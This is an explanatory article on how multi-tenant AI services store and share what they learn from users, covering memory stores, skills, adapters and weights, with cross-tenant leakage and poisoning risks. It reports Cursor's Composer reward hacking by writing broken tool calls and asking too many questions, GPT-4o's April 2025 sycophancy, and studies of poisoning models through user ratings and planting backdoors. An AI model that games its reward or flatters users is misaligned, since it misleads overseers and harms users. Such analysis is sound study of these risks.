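# Per-user versus shared learning in multi-tenant AI services

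## What a service learns, where it is kept and who is affected

A multi-tenant AI service is one running system that serves many customers, called tenants, at once. A tenant is usually an organisation with many users. The service can learn from its users by saving a preference, turning a complaint into a rule, or training its model on their ratings. The provider then has to decide who gets the result. Under per-user or per-tenant learning, what the service learns from one user or tenant applies only to that user or tenant. Under pooled learning, also called shared learning, the provider draws on many users' activity and applies the result to all of them. Many services do some of each. The choice affects how fast a fix spreads and how private data, honest mistakes and deliberate attacks pass from one customer to another.

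For example, a furniture retailer, a hotel group and an electricity supplier might rent the same support assistant from one provider. Staff at each company use it to answer customers and to issue refunds through a payment tool that all three share. When the assistant fails to refund one of the retailer's customers, Dana, who works on the retailer's support desk, types a correction. She writes that Mr Lindqvist's refund failed because the payment tool rejects reference numbers with dashes. She adds that refunds above £200 need a manager's approval (the assistant had assumed £500).

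The part about dashes applies to everyone who uses the payment tool. The £200 limit applies only at the retailer. Mr Lindqvist's name doesn't help anyone outside the retailer, and nobody outside should see it. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the people for whom a lesson is valid and the people who may safely see it are different groups, and that only people in both should receive it.

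### Four places to keep a correction

The simplest place to keep what a service learns is a memory store, which holds text or records that an AI system saves and reads back in later sessions, without any change to the model. *Using agent memory*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for agents built on its Claude models, describes a typical one, a collection of text documents that the agent sees as an ordinary folder. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and mark each as read-only or writable, so Dana's assistant might read a folder of company rules that it cannot alter and write to a second folder that serves her alone. Developers can open, edit or delete any entry, but every change leaves an older version behind, and these versions outlast the entry, generally until 30 days after they were written. A developer who wants Mr Lindqvist's name gone sooner also has to redact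 those versions. In Microsoft's code editor, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes the entry, and permanent deletion happens on a separate settings page.

A provider can also have a person review a correction before storing it. *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a demonstration by the data company Snowflake, starts much like Dana's case. A user asks how many orders a shop had in 2025, gets the answer 11,450, and gives it a thumbs-down, commenting that the count looks too high. A language model reads the comment and the record of how the agent reached its figure, then drafts a note asking whether test orders belong in the count. A person responsible for the data replies that they don't and approves the rule. Later, a different user asks about the first half of 2026. The agent retrieves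 the rule and correctly answers 5,451; without the rule, it answered 5,734. This is a vendor's demonstration on synthetic data, but it shows how one user's vague complaint can lead to a change in another user's answer without any retraining.

A library of reusable instructions, which developers often call skills, is also text, but each skill is a procedure for one kind of task. Dana's remark about dashes would become a step in the instructions for issuing a refund. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that users never write to directly. The system uploads records of everyone's sessions and groups them by the skill each session used. An AI agent then compares the successes with the failures and rewrites the skill where the evidence supports a change. At night the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and if the new one does better, every user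 has it the next morning. Anyone with access to the library can read it, and an operator can edit or remove a skill like any other file. Removing only Dana's contribution is harder, because a rewritten step may be based on several people's sessions.

The other two places are inside the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that a provider adds to a shared model to specialise it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. To make one, the provider collects examples, such as the assistant's bad answer and Dana's better one, and runs a training job on them. The resulting file of numbers can't be read as a list of lessons, but it is easy to delete. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, gave each of four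 invented users a folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes, holding a personal adapter and a few other settings, and kept everything personal out of the shared weights. They removed a user by deleting the folder, and tested this by comparing the model's output without the folder against a baseline with no personal data. The two agreed, within a margin for random variation, in 82 to 89 per cent of checks. They attributed the failures to chance differences in the generated text, which is plausible because the shared weights had never held any of the users' data.

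Finally, the provider alone can train the main model on the correction, and the change reaches everyone whose requests run through that model. Again, nobody can read what the model learned. Deleting the correction is much harder than with an adapter, because the training changes weights that many other examples also shaped. The reliable way to remove it is to return to a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from before the correction and train again without it, which is very expensive for a large model.

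Machine unlearning aims to remove data from a trained model with less computation than retraining, but the results for private data are discouraging. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five existing unlearning methods to part of the data. After one of these methods, the model typically answered a question about a postcode with nonsense. But the method had worked by moving the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking of what to write next. By choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step, the researchers recovered up to 97 per cent of the postcodes. This requires access to the model's internal scores, which an auditor or the provider could have but an ordinary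 customer normally would not.

One correction may also be stored in several places. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats deleting a record, suppressing an answer and clearing a memory as different operations with different results. An operator can remove the correction from the model and still leave a copy in a search index, a cache or an agent's notes, where the service may later pick it up again.

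### Who gets it: user, tenant or everyone

Scope is the set of users whose later sessions a learned item can affect: one user, one tenant or everyone. Where a service stores the item does not determine its scope, even though notes seem private and model weights seem shared. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues observe that a provider can store what it learns in text or in weights, and can do either separately for different users or centrally for all of them.

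Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, stores both preferences that affect only one person's sessions and facts about a code repository that reach everyone who uses Copilot's memory there. Only people with permission to change the code can give rise to a repository fact, and GitHub deletes entries of either kind that go unused for 28 days. GitHub (2026) announced in May that the prompt asking permission to save an entry now shows which kind it will be, so a user in Dana's position would know before agreeing whether her colleagues could see it.

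In Claude Tag, an assistant that works in a team's chat channels, memory belongs to the channel rather than to individual users. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, what the assistant learns in a public channel is available across the workspace, while each private channel has its own store. Anyone in a channel can change what the assistant has saved there.

Data with different scopes can be kept in the same store. *AIM* (2026), a design for systems with many users and many agents, holds everything in one index and marks each entry public or private. A search returns only what the user may see, and only the creator of an entry can change or delete it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses finer labels for entries scoped to a single agent, a group of agents or a whole tenant, and for a restricted class governed by explicit policy. Tenant isolation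 means the technical controls that keep one tenant's data and learning away from other tenants. In designs like these, it depends on the software applying the right label every time.

Model weights can be separate or shared in much the same way. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for software architects, describes models trained on one tenant's data and used only for that tenant, a single model for all tenants, and a common base model that the provider tunes separately for each tenant. The table shows how the choices apply to Dana's correction.

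| Where the lesson is kept | One user | One tenant | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Dana's own notes, like Copilot's personal preferences at GitHub | Notes for all the retailer's staff, like the workspace memory that Anthropic describes | An entry that staff at all three companies can read, like a public entry in *AIM* |
| Instruction library | A refund procedure that only Dana's assistant loads | The retailer's own refund procedure | One procedure for every user, as with Ma and colleagues |
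| Adapter | A personal adapter, as with Schneider and colleagues | A shared base model with an adapter tuned on the retailer's data | One refund adapter that all three companies use |
| Main weights | A whole model for Dana alone: possible, seldom worth the cost | A tenant-specific model in the sense of Microsoft | One model trained on data from all three companies |

### Leakage, contamination and poisoning

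Cross-user leakage happens when one user's private information reaches another user. Suppose the assistant saves Dana's message word for word in a store shared by all three companies. A clerk at the hotel group then asks why refunds keep failing, and the answer includes Mr Lindqvist's name.

Contamination happens when a harmless item learned from one user causes a wrong result for another. The hotel group lets its clerks refund up to £1,000, but its assistant has picked up Dana's £200 limit and starts holding every refund above that for a manager. The limit was correct for Dana, no secret has leaked, and nobody meant any harm.

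Poisoning is deliberately feeding a system material so that it learns something harmful. A fraudster posing as a customer of the electricity supplier could write to the support desk with false claims about its refund policy, hoping the assistant saves them as fact and later approves refunds it should have refused. If the three companies share a store, the retailer and the hotel group may start paying wrongful refunds too. Pacchiardi and colleagues make a similar distinction between drift through ordinary use and deliberate manipulation, and point out that both can lead to the same bad behaviour. An operator who finds a wrong refund limit therefore can't tell from the limit alone whether someone planted it.

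These problems can occur even when tenants are kept apart. Dana's colleagues can still see something she meant only for herself, and a false entry in her own notes will keep misleading her until someone finds it. A narrow scope does reduce the blast radius, the number of users or tenants that one error or attack can affect.

### Why pool, and why separate

The main argument for pooling is that it gives the provider more evidence. Dana saw one refund fail and blamed the dashes, but she could be wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for one odd case. If forty people at three companies hit the same fault, and their refunds go through once they drop the dashes, the provider has good grounds for changing the procedure. The hotel's clerks then get the fix before most of them have met the problem. Pooling can also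 save the provider money. According to Microsoft's guide, separate models need more computing and storage as tenants are added, whereas the resources for training one shared model typically grow more slowly than the number of tenants.

Customers report large gains from agents that keep lessons between sessions. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the online retailer Rakuten reports 97 per cent fewer first-pass errors. But Rakuten's agents learned within the company's own workspace, so the figure is evidence for memory within one tenant and has little bearing on pooling lessons across several.

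The reasons to keep each tenant's learning separate are privacy, fit and containment of mistakes. Microsoft recommends a tenant-specific model where the data is sensitive or where what is learned from one tenant doesn't apply to another, and warns that training across tenants with very different data can make a model less accurate. It also advises providers to treat a model as about as sensitive as its training data, and to decide how they will respond if a tenant objects to the use of its data to train a model that serves others. If Dana's correction is wrong, separate learning confines the mistake to the retailer.

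Much of this disagreement arises because providers can't perfectly separate lessons that are safe to share from private details. Few people would object to sharing the point about dashes, but nobody would want Mr Lindqvist's name shared with it. Both arrive in the same message, and software often has to separate them.

### When learning continues after release

A model with fixed weights and no memory does not change after release, so the developer tests the same version that every user gets. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this description is becoming outdated. Systems already adapt within a session, many now save text from one session to the next, and researchers are actively studying changes to the weights after release. On its first day, the support assistant is identical at all three companies. After six months of separate learning, the companies have three different assistants.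 With pooled learning they still share one, but it too differs from the version the provider tested.

How much that matters depends partly on whether the learning is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how far the system can drift from the tested version. Notes stored alongside fixed weights are bounded in a useful sense, because an operator can detach them and get the released model back. Repeated training of the main weights has no built-in limit, and going back to an old checkpoint discards the good lessons along with the bad. According to Transformer, if a model updated its weights on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

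Learning can also be legible or opaque. Dana's manager can read a note containing the £200 limit and check the figure. If the limit is in the weights, the manager can only ask the assistant questions and see how it behaves. Legibility helps little if a store has thousands of entries and no one looks at them.

Last, learning can be individual or shared in scope. These properties vary by degree, and they combine. A shared text store is legible, but a bad entry can affect the next session anyone opens, without a training run. Shared learning in the main weights usually spreads more slowly. If it is also unbounded, a wrong lesson reaches every tenant, nobody can find it by reading the weights, and there is no separate file to delete.

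## One model updated from everyone's use: Cursor and ChatGPT

In 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, routinely trained the main weights of a shared model on its users' reactions and could release a new version several times a day. OpenAI had similarly used ChatGPT users' reactions in April 2025, in a single update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people. In both cases, training gave the shared model habits that the company did not want, and those habits reached everyone who used it.

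### How Cursor's loop works

Developers usually train coding models in simulation, by copying real software projects, setting the model tasks in them and scoring the results. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why Cursor also wanted feedback from live use for its coding model, Composer. The person giving instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, and errors in the simulated person carry over into the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model's actions earn a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In Cursor's "real-time" version, the reward is based on people's use of Composer in their ordinary work.

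Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and it then behaves differently than it would in production.

One cycle runs like this:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
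2. Software in the editor records how they react. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, from these sessions.
3. Cursor converts the reactions into rewards.
4. A training run calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
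6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the next cycle starts.

The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor has published little about which user reactions count. Cassano says only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output, and Jackson and colleagues mention that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes.

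The short cycle matters because feedback on an old version is a poor guide to improving a new one. Suppose users on Monday prefer shorter answers, and by Wednesday the model already writes them. If Cursor were still training on Monday's reactions, it would keep shortening the answers after users had stopped wanting it. Jackson and colleagues keep the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy", meaning that all or nearly all of it comes from the version they are about to change. This leaves the training computers idle for long periods while reactions come in, as Cassano explains.

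Live training also can't produce a good model from scratch, because people abandon a bad assistant and then there are no reactions to learn from. Cursor therefore started Composer 2 from an existing open model, Kimi 2.5, trained it further on code and in simulation, and uses live training only on models that are already good enough to release.

### Why noisy feedback favours pooling

One user's reaction is weak evidence of how well the model did. A developer may delete good code because she has changed her mind, or keep bad code because she hasn't read it. In simulation, a trainer can reduce this problem by having the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so that differences in score reflect what the model did. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that provided much of the training infrastructure, points out in the same interview that a live request yields only one attempt.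 If the user is unhappy, the trainer can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the request was hopeless.

Averaging over many sessions reduces random error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of sessions, so halving the error takes four times as many. Jackson and colleagues report that their live training needs large batches before it makes visible progress.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of sessions end with an annoyed message and a better version of the model would reduce that to 9.7 per cent. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a test would need about 155,000 sessions with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. A company with 200 developers who each run 20 sessions a day would need eleven weeks to collect the total of about 310,000 sessions. A service with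 a million sessions a day would need less than eight hours. Training is a different procedure from testing, but it relies on the same noisy reactions to identify which behaviour worked better.

The technical case for pooling is that many improvements are too small for any one customer's data to reveal, but worth having because they recur in millions of sessions. This argument works best for skills that everyone needs, such as calling a tool correctly. It hardly applies to a local rule like Dana's £200 refund limit, which averaging across customers would tend to erase. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that coding patterns differ between organisations, and say that Cursor is exploring organisation-specific versions of Composer.

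Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. With Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, baseline rates or margins of error. The largest improvement was in speed rather than code quality.

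The first two results are modest and plausible, though an edit can also survive because nobody noticed it was wrong. They also come from an early stage of the work. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, the company removed its pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 in July 2026 and added one on Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI.

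### Two faults that Composer learned

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. A model scored on the simplicity of its code might split the code into far too many tiny functions. Jackson and colleagues think the risk is greater in live training, because the model can exploit a weakness anywhere between the user's screen and the final reward, including in how Cursor collects the data.

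The first of their two examples arose there. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and it sometimes writes a call so badly that the tool can't run. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data, so training penalised Composer for a genuine attempt that failed but not for a broken call on the same task. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the rewards are enough to explain it, because training made failed attempts rarer and broken calls, which were never penalised, took their place. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

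The other fault came from the reward itself. It could penalise Composer for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question, because a question left no code to judge. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, just as Dana's assistant should ask which refund she means if she has two open. But the reward didn't penalise Composer for asking too many questions, so it asked more and edited less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

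Release tests can easily miss a fault of this kind, because if each version edits only slightly less than the one before, comparing the two shows no obvious problem. A drop of half a per cent with each five-hourly update would add up to about 15 per cent in a week. A provider that updates this often also needs to compare each version with one from weeks earlier.

### Whose work trains the model

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor does not train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and use them to train its models. Individuals choose the setting when they create an account, and the choice is easy to get wrong. Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed training by accident.

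Companies get more protection. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says administrators can lock Privacy Mode on for all their staff, and that it is on by default for some customers. The page is inconsistent about which customers, since one passage applies the default to all teams and another only to teams on the Enterprise plan.

More than half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to an undated figure from the company's security page that a customer quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If that is still true, only a minority of users contribute training data, and individuals and small firms are probably overrepresented among them, because large companies have the most reason to opt out. As Cursor describes it, Privacy Mode limits what the company takes from a user but doesn't affect which checkpoint the user receives, so companies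 that opt out are still exposed to mistakes the model learns from other users. A bank that contributed nothing to Composer's training, for example, could still have received a version that wrote broken tool calls.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also raised the question of who else may train on the data. In February 2026, Cursor stated in its entry in the app directory of Slack, the workplace chat service, that data from users without Privacy Mode was "never for third-party training". Cursor and SpaceX began working together on model training in April. On 25 May, before the sale closed, Elon Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2026) that the training of a new Grok model had included "a lot of Cursor data". That phrase could cover material other than customers' code, so the post doesn't prove that anyone broke Cursor's promise. In August, Cursor announced that the sale was complete and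 said it would build stronger and cheaper models on SpaceX's computers. The promise about third-party training protects users less now that SpaceX owns Cursor and is arguably no longer a third party.

The basic rule survived the sale. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same on and off conditions from a copy captured on 9 September. Other wording changed around it:

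- In July, ConductAtlas found that Cursor had stopped naming the outside companies that run its models and had added SpaceXAI to the providers whose documentation users should read.
- On 1 October, ConductAtlas recorded that Cursor had removed a statement that it does not "sell" or "share" personal data for targeted advertising. Removing the statement doesn't show that Cursor has started selling data.
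- In the privacy policy dated 11 October, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Cursor rules out training on what users type unless, among other exceptions, the material has been flagged for security review or the user has explicitly agreed.

Grok Bot, a newer product, is a personal agent that Cursor's staff developed for SpaceX. Its data flows are separate from those that Privacy Mode covers in the editor. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry connected with Grok Bot's development. In August, Cursor launched Origin, a code-hosting service, and turned it on by default for paying customers without publishing any data terms for it (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*).

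On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. For existing users this mainly meant a new name and a faster, rewritten interface, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The name can cause confusion because SpaceX already had a separate coding tool called Grok Build. In July a security researcher found that this older tool was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed, and SpaceXAI promised to delete everything it had received, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Jackson and colleagues' account concerns Composer, so the renamed product may not train its models the way they described.

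### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic: its answers favoured pleasing the user over honesty or good advice. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it praised almost any idea, and users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In the longer one, OpenAI adds that the model fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

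OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, which measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written principles, and whether users liked it. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with these signals and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight OpenAI gives each signal therefore affects which answers the model learns to give.

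The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the effect of people's preference for agreement. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but they have not been shown to be its only cause. In its shorter explanation, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

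A rival explanation was the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted versions from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. The comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI had changed the system prompt as an emergency fix, so the two versions would have differed even if the original had done no harm.

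OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

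The omission is striking because OpenAI had already written that its models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. A written principle has little effect in this kind of training unless a reward or test measures whether the model follows it.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model went to GPT-4o users in general, including those who had never rated an answer and those who would have disliked the flattery. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

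### Do real users make such faults easier to catch?

The faults at both companies came from rewards that differed slightly from what the company wanted, and anyone who received an affected version was exposed to those faults. Neither case involved an attacker, although someone could submit dishonest ratings through the same channels. OpenAI had made one large update and still had the previous version, so it could go back to it. Cursor corrected its data and its reward and continued training.

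Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition".

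ChatGPT's reward did not capture what users wanted, and users' reactions hid the fault. People who tried the flattering model approved of it, which was part of the reason OpenAI released it. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces random noise but does not remove a consistent bias toward answers that agree with the rater. This limits the case for pooling feedback across users, since pooling supplies a larger sample.

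OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and within two days of completing the release it knew that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Users' descriptions of what was happening exposed the flattery much better than their ratings of single answers had.

Cursor's argument is stronger for coding. A broken tool call fails at once, and Jackson and colleagues report that most users react within an hour of a suggested edit. Bad advice that someone enjoyed hearing may take weeks to do harm, and by then no rating connects the harm to the answer. Some coding errors also do harm only later. If Composer leaves a security hole that nobody spots, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success.

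Even on Cursor's own evidence, users deserve only part of the credit. Cursor caught the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. OpenAI had no such measure for flattery, and the closest it had was its testers' unease. A provider that trains on users' reactions therefore needs a check that is independent of them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

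### Would separate learning have prevented the flattery?

If OpenAI had applied each person's ratings only to that person's model, people who always marked down flattery, or who never rated responses, would not have received a flattering model just because others enjoyed it. Far fewer people would probably have been affected.

But per-user models would have been open to the same bias. Users who gave a thumbs-up to agreement would have trained their own assistants to agree with them, and the people most eager to have a delusion or a reckless plan supported might well have rewarded it most. Separate learning could have concentrated the flattery on the users it was most likely to hurt. The fault would also have been harder to find and fix. In April 2025, huge numbers of people saw the same behaviour in the same week and could compare their experiences, and OpenAI could fix it for all of them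 with one rollback. With a different model for each person, OpenAI would have had to look for the fault user by user, and many affected users would have had no reason to complain.

Few individuals rate enough answers to train a model's weights reliably, so a service is more likely to adapt to one person through saved notes. These notes can also encourage flattery. Suppose the support assistant has noted that Dana is sure dashes in reference numbers cause failed refunds. Another refund fails because the payment tool is down, and she asks whether the dashes are to blame again. Because of the note, the assistant may agree with her, even though nobody has trained it on her ratings.

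OpenAI has seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but said in May 2025 that it had no evidence of a broad increase. This observation comes from the company's own service, without published figures, and doesn't show how often the problem occurs or which kinds of notes cause it. Still, it suggests that keeping learning private isn't enough to prevent flattery. The April update included changes to memory as well as the pooled ratings, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of pooled learning.

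OpenAI's response included more personalisation. In its first explanation, it said a single default could not suit 500 million people, and promised a choice of several personalities and easier ways to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour. A setting that a user picks is safer in one respect than a preference inferred from ratings. A user who chooses a blunt assistant keeps it even if she tends to press thumbs-up when it agrees with her, provided the service doesn't also learn from her ratings.

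## A few users' ratings that change the model for everyone

The ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery came from ordinary users with no plan to corrupt the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025, later revised) tested whether a dishonest user could do harm with the same buttons, even though millions of honest ratings might outweigh a few false ones. The attacker in the study has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and give the answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After training on a few hundred such ratings, a small model often preferred false statements to true ones, even on questions that didn't include the attacker's prompt.

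Researchers including Rando and Tramèr (2023) and Fu and colleagues (2024) had already poisoned preference data. Hilel and colleagues point out that attackers in the earlier work could also tamper with the answers in the training data, which a user of a chat service can't do.

One reason to think user ratings were safe was that people can only reward or discourage what the model itself writes. Another was that researchers often describe training on ratings as shallow, meaning that it changes a model's tone or how readily it refuses, but not what it treats as fact.

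### How approving one answer moves the model

The attacker writes a request that makes the model about equally likely to give a false answer or a true one, and approves the false answer whenever it appears. The service stores the request, the answer and the rating. Unlike a false entry in a memory store, these records have no effect until the provider next trains the model.

The even odds matter because a thumbs-up trains the model to give the approved answer more often. Training can't make the false answer more frequent if the model already gives it every time, and the attacker has few chances to approve it if the model almost never gives it.

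In a simplified case with only two possible answers, let *p* be the probability that the model gives the false one. The attacker can approve the false answer in a fraction *p* of attempts, and each approval shifts the model's preference (strictly, the log-odds) in proportion to 1 − *p*. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so each attempt is roughly 25 times as effective at even odds. A thumbs-down on the true answer also shifts the model towards the false one.

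Other users never see the attacker's request, but their answers come from the same weights. Training adjusts those weights to make the false statement more likely, and a thumbs-up does not limit the change to the attacker's artificial request. If the support assistant in Dana's example learned from ratings, a fraudster could repeatedly approve a false claim that refunds need no receipt, and a hotel clerk who later asked about receipts could get the same false answer.

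The effect should carry over more when the attacker's request resembles the question other people will ask. Hilel and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions of the attack, one of which included the plain question in the attacker's request.

### What the ratings changed

Most of the results come from Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers cross-checked them on a Qwen model of similar size. In the basic experiment, they trained an adapter for Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary preferences. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual approvals and disapprovals, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

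The researchers showed the model a false statement and a true one and recorded how often it gave the false one the higher probability. For an invented jungle animal, this rose from 5 per cent of questions to 51 per cent, and to 65 per cent when the attacker's request included the plain question. An attacker who could write the training answers directly reached 97 per cent. The rise from 5 to 51 per cent is large, but the model still gave the true statement the higher probability about half the time.

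The researchers also tried invented financial headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. The model's preference for the false version rose from 34 per cent to about 81 per cent. Hilel and colleagues say the starting figure was high because Zephyr is a weak model that tends to make things up. Zephyr's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60 per cent throughout, so a provider that checked only the usual benchmarks would have seen nothing wrong.

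In another experiment, the attacker rewarded code that did not check whether a program had connected to the genuine server. This attack required more poisoned training data. In the first version of the study, the attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples, and the model's preference for the insecure code rose from at most 3 per cent to 53 per cent. When the researchers later let the model write its own answers, 60 per cent contained the insecure code.

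Planting invented facts and false news worked much less often in that open-ended test, where another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer repeated the planted claim or showed its influence. The share of poisoned answers reached 16 per cent only with 10,000 training examples, half of them from the attacker, and no single user of a large service would supply half of its ratings. The attack readily changed which of two statements the model rated as more probable, but seldom made it state the false one in an open-ended answer. Insecure code may be easier to plant because it takes only a small change to an answer the model would have written anyway, whereas a false fact has to replace most of the answer.

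The effect was also much smaller under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It was 5 per cent in the open-ended test and 11 per cent in multiple choice, though the wording makes it somewhat unclear what the second figure measures. Hilel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept given KTO's 51 to 65 per cent.

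Whether the attack is worth attempting may therefore depend on the provider's training method. Neither OpenAI's mix of reward signals nor Cursor's live training matches the methods in these experiments.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

Honest ratings weakened the attack surprisingly little. Hilel and colleagues repeated the false-news experiment with up to 1,000 poisoned examples and up to 10,000 ordinary ones, training 240 models for each combination. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, the model preferred the false news 75 to 87 per cent of the time. They report 73 per cent with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, although a passage in the paper's first version seems to give that figure for 1,000 poisoned examples.

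Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish only when the prompt contained a chosen trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

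In fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that specialises a model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with little effect on the attack. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor started working at between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, and the trend was similar for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

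A likely reason is that clean data weakens an attack only if it pushes the model the other way. A million honest ratings of recipes and poems contain no information about an invented animal. The attacker supplies every rating on that topic, however small their share of the total. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) shows mathematically that when most of the feedback in a context is hostile, no method of averaging can recover the truth from feedback alone, so the system needs outside checks.

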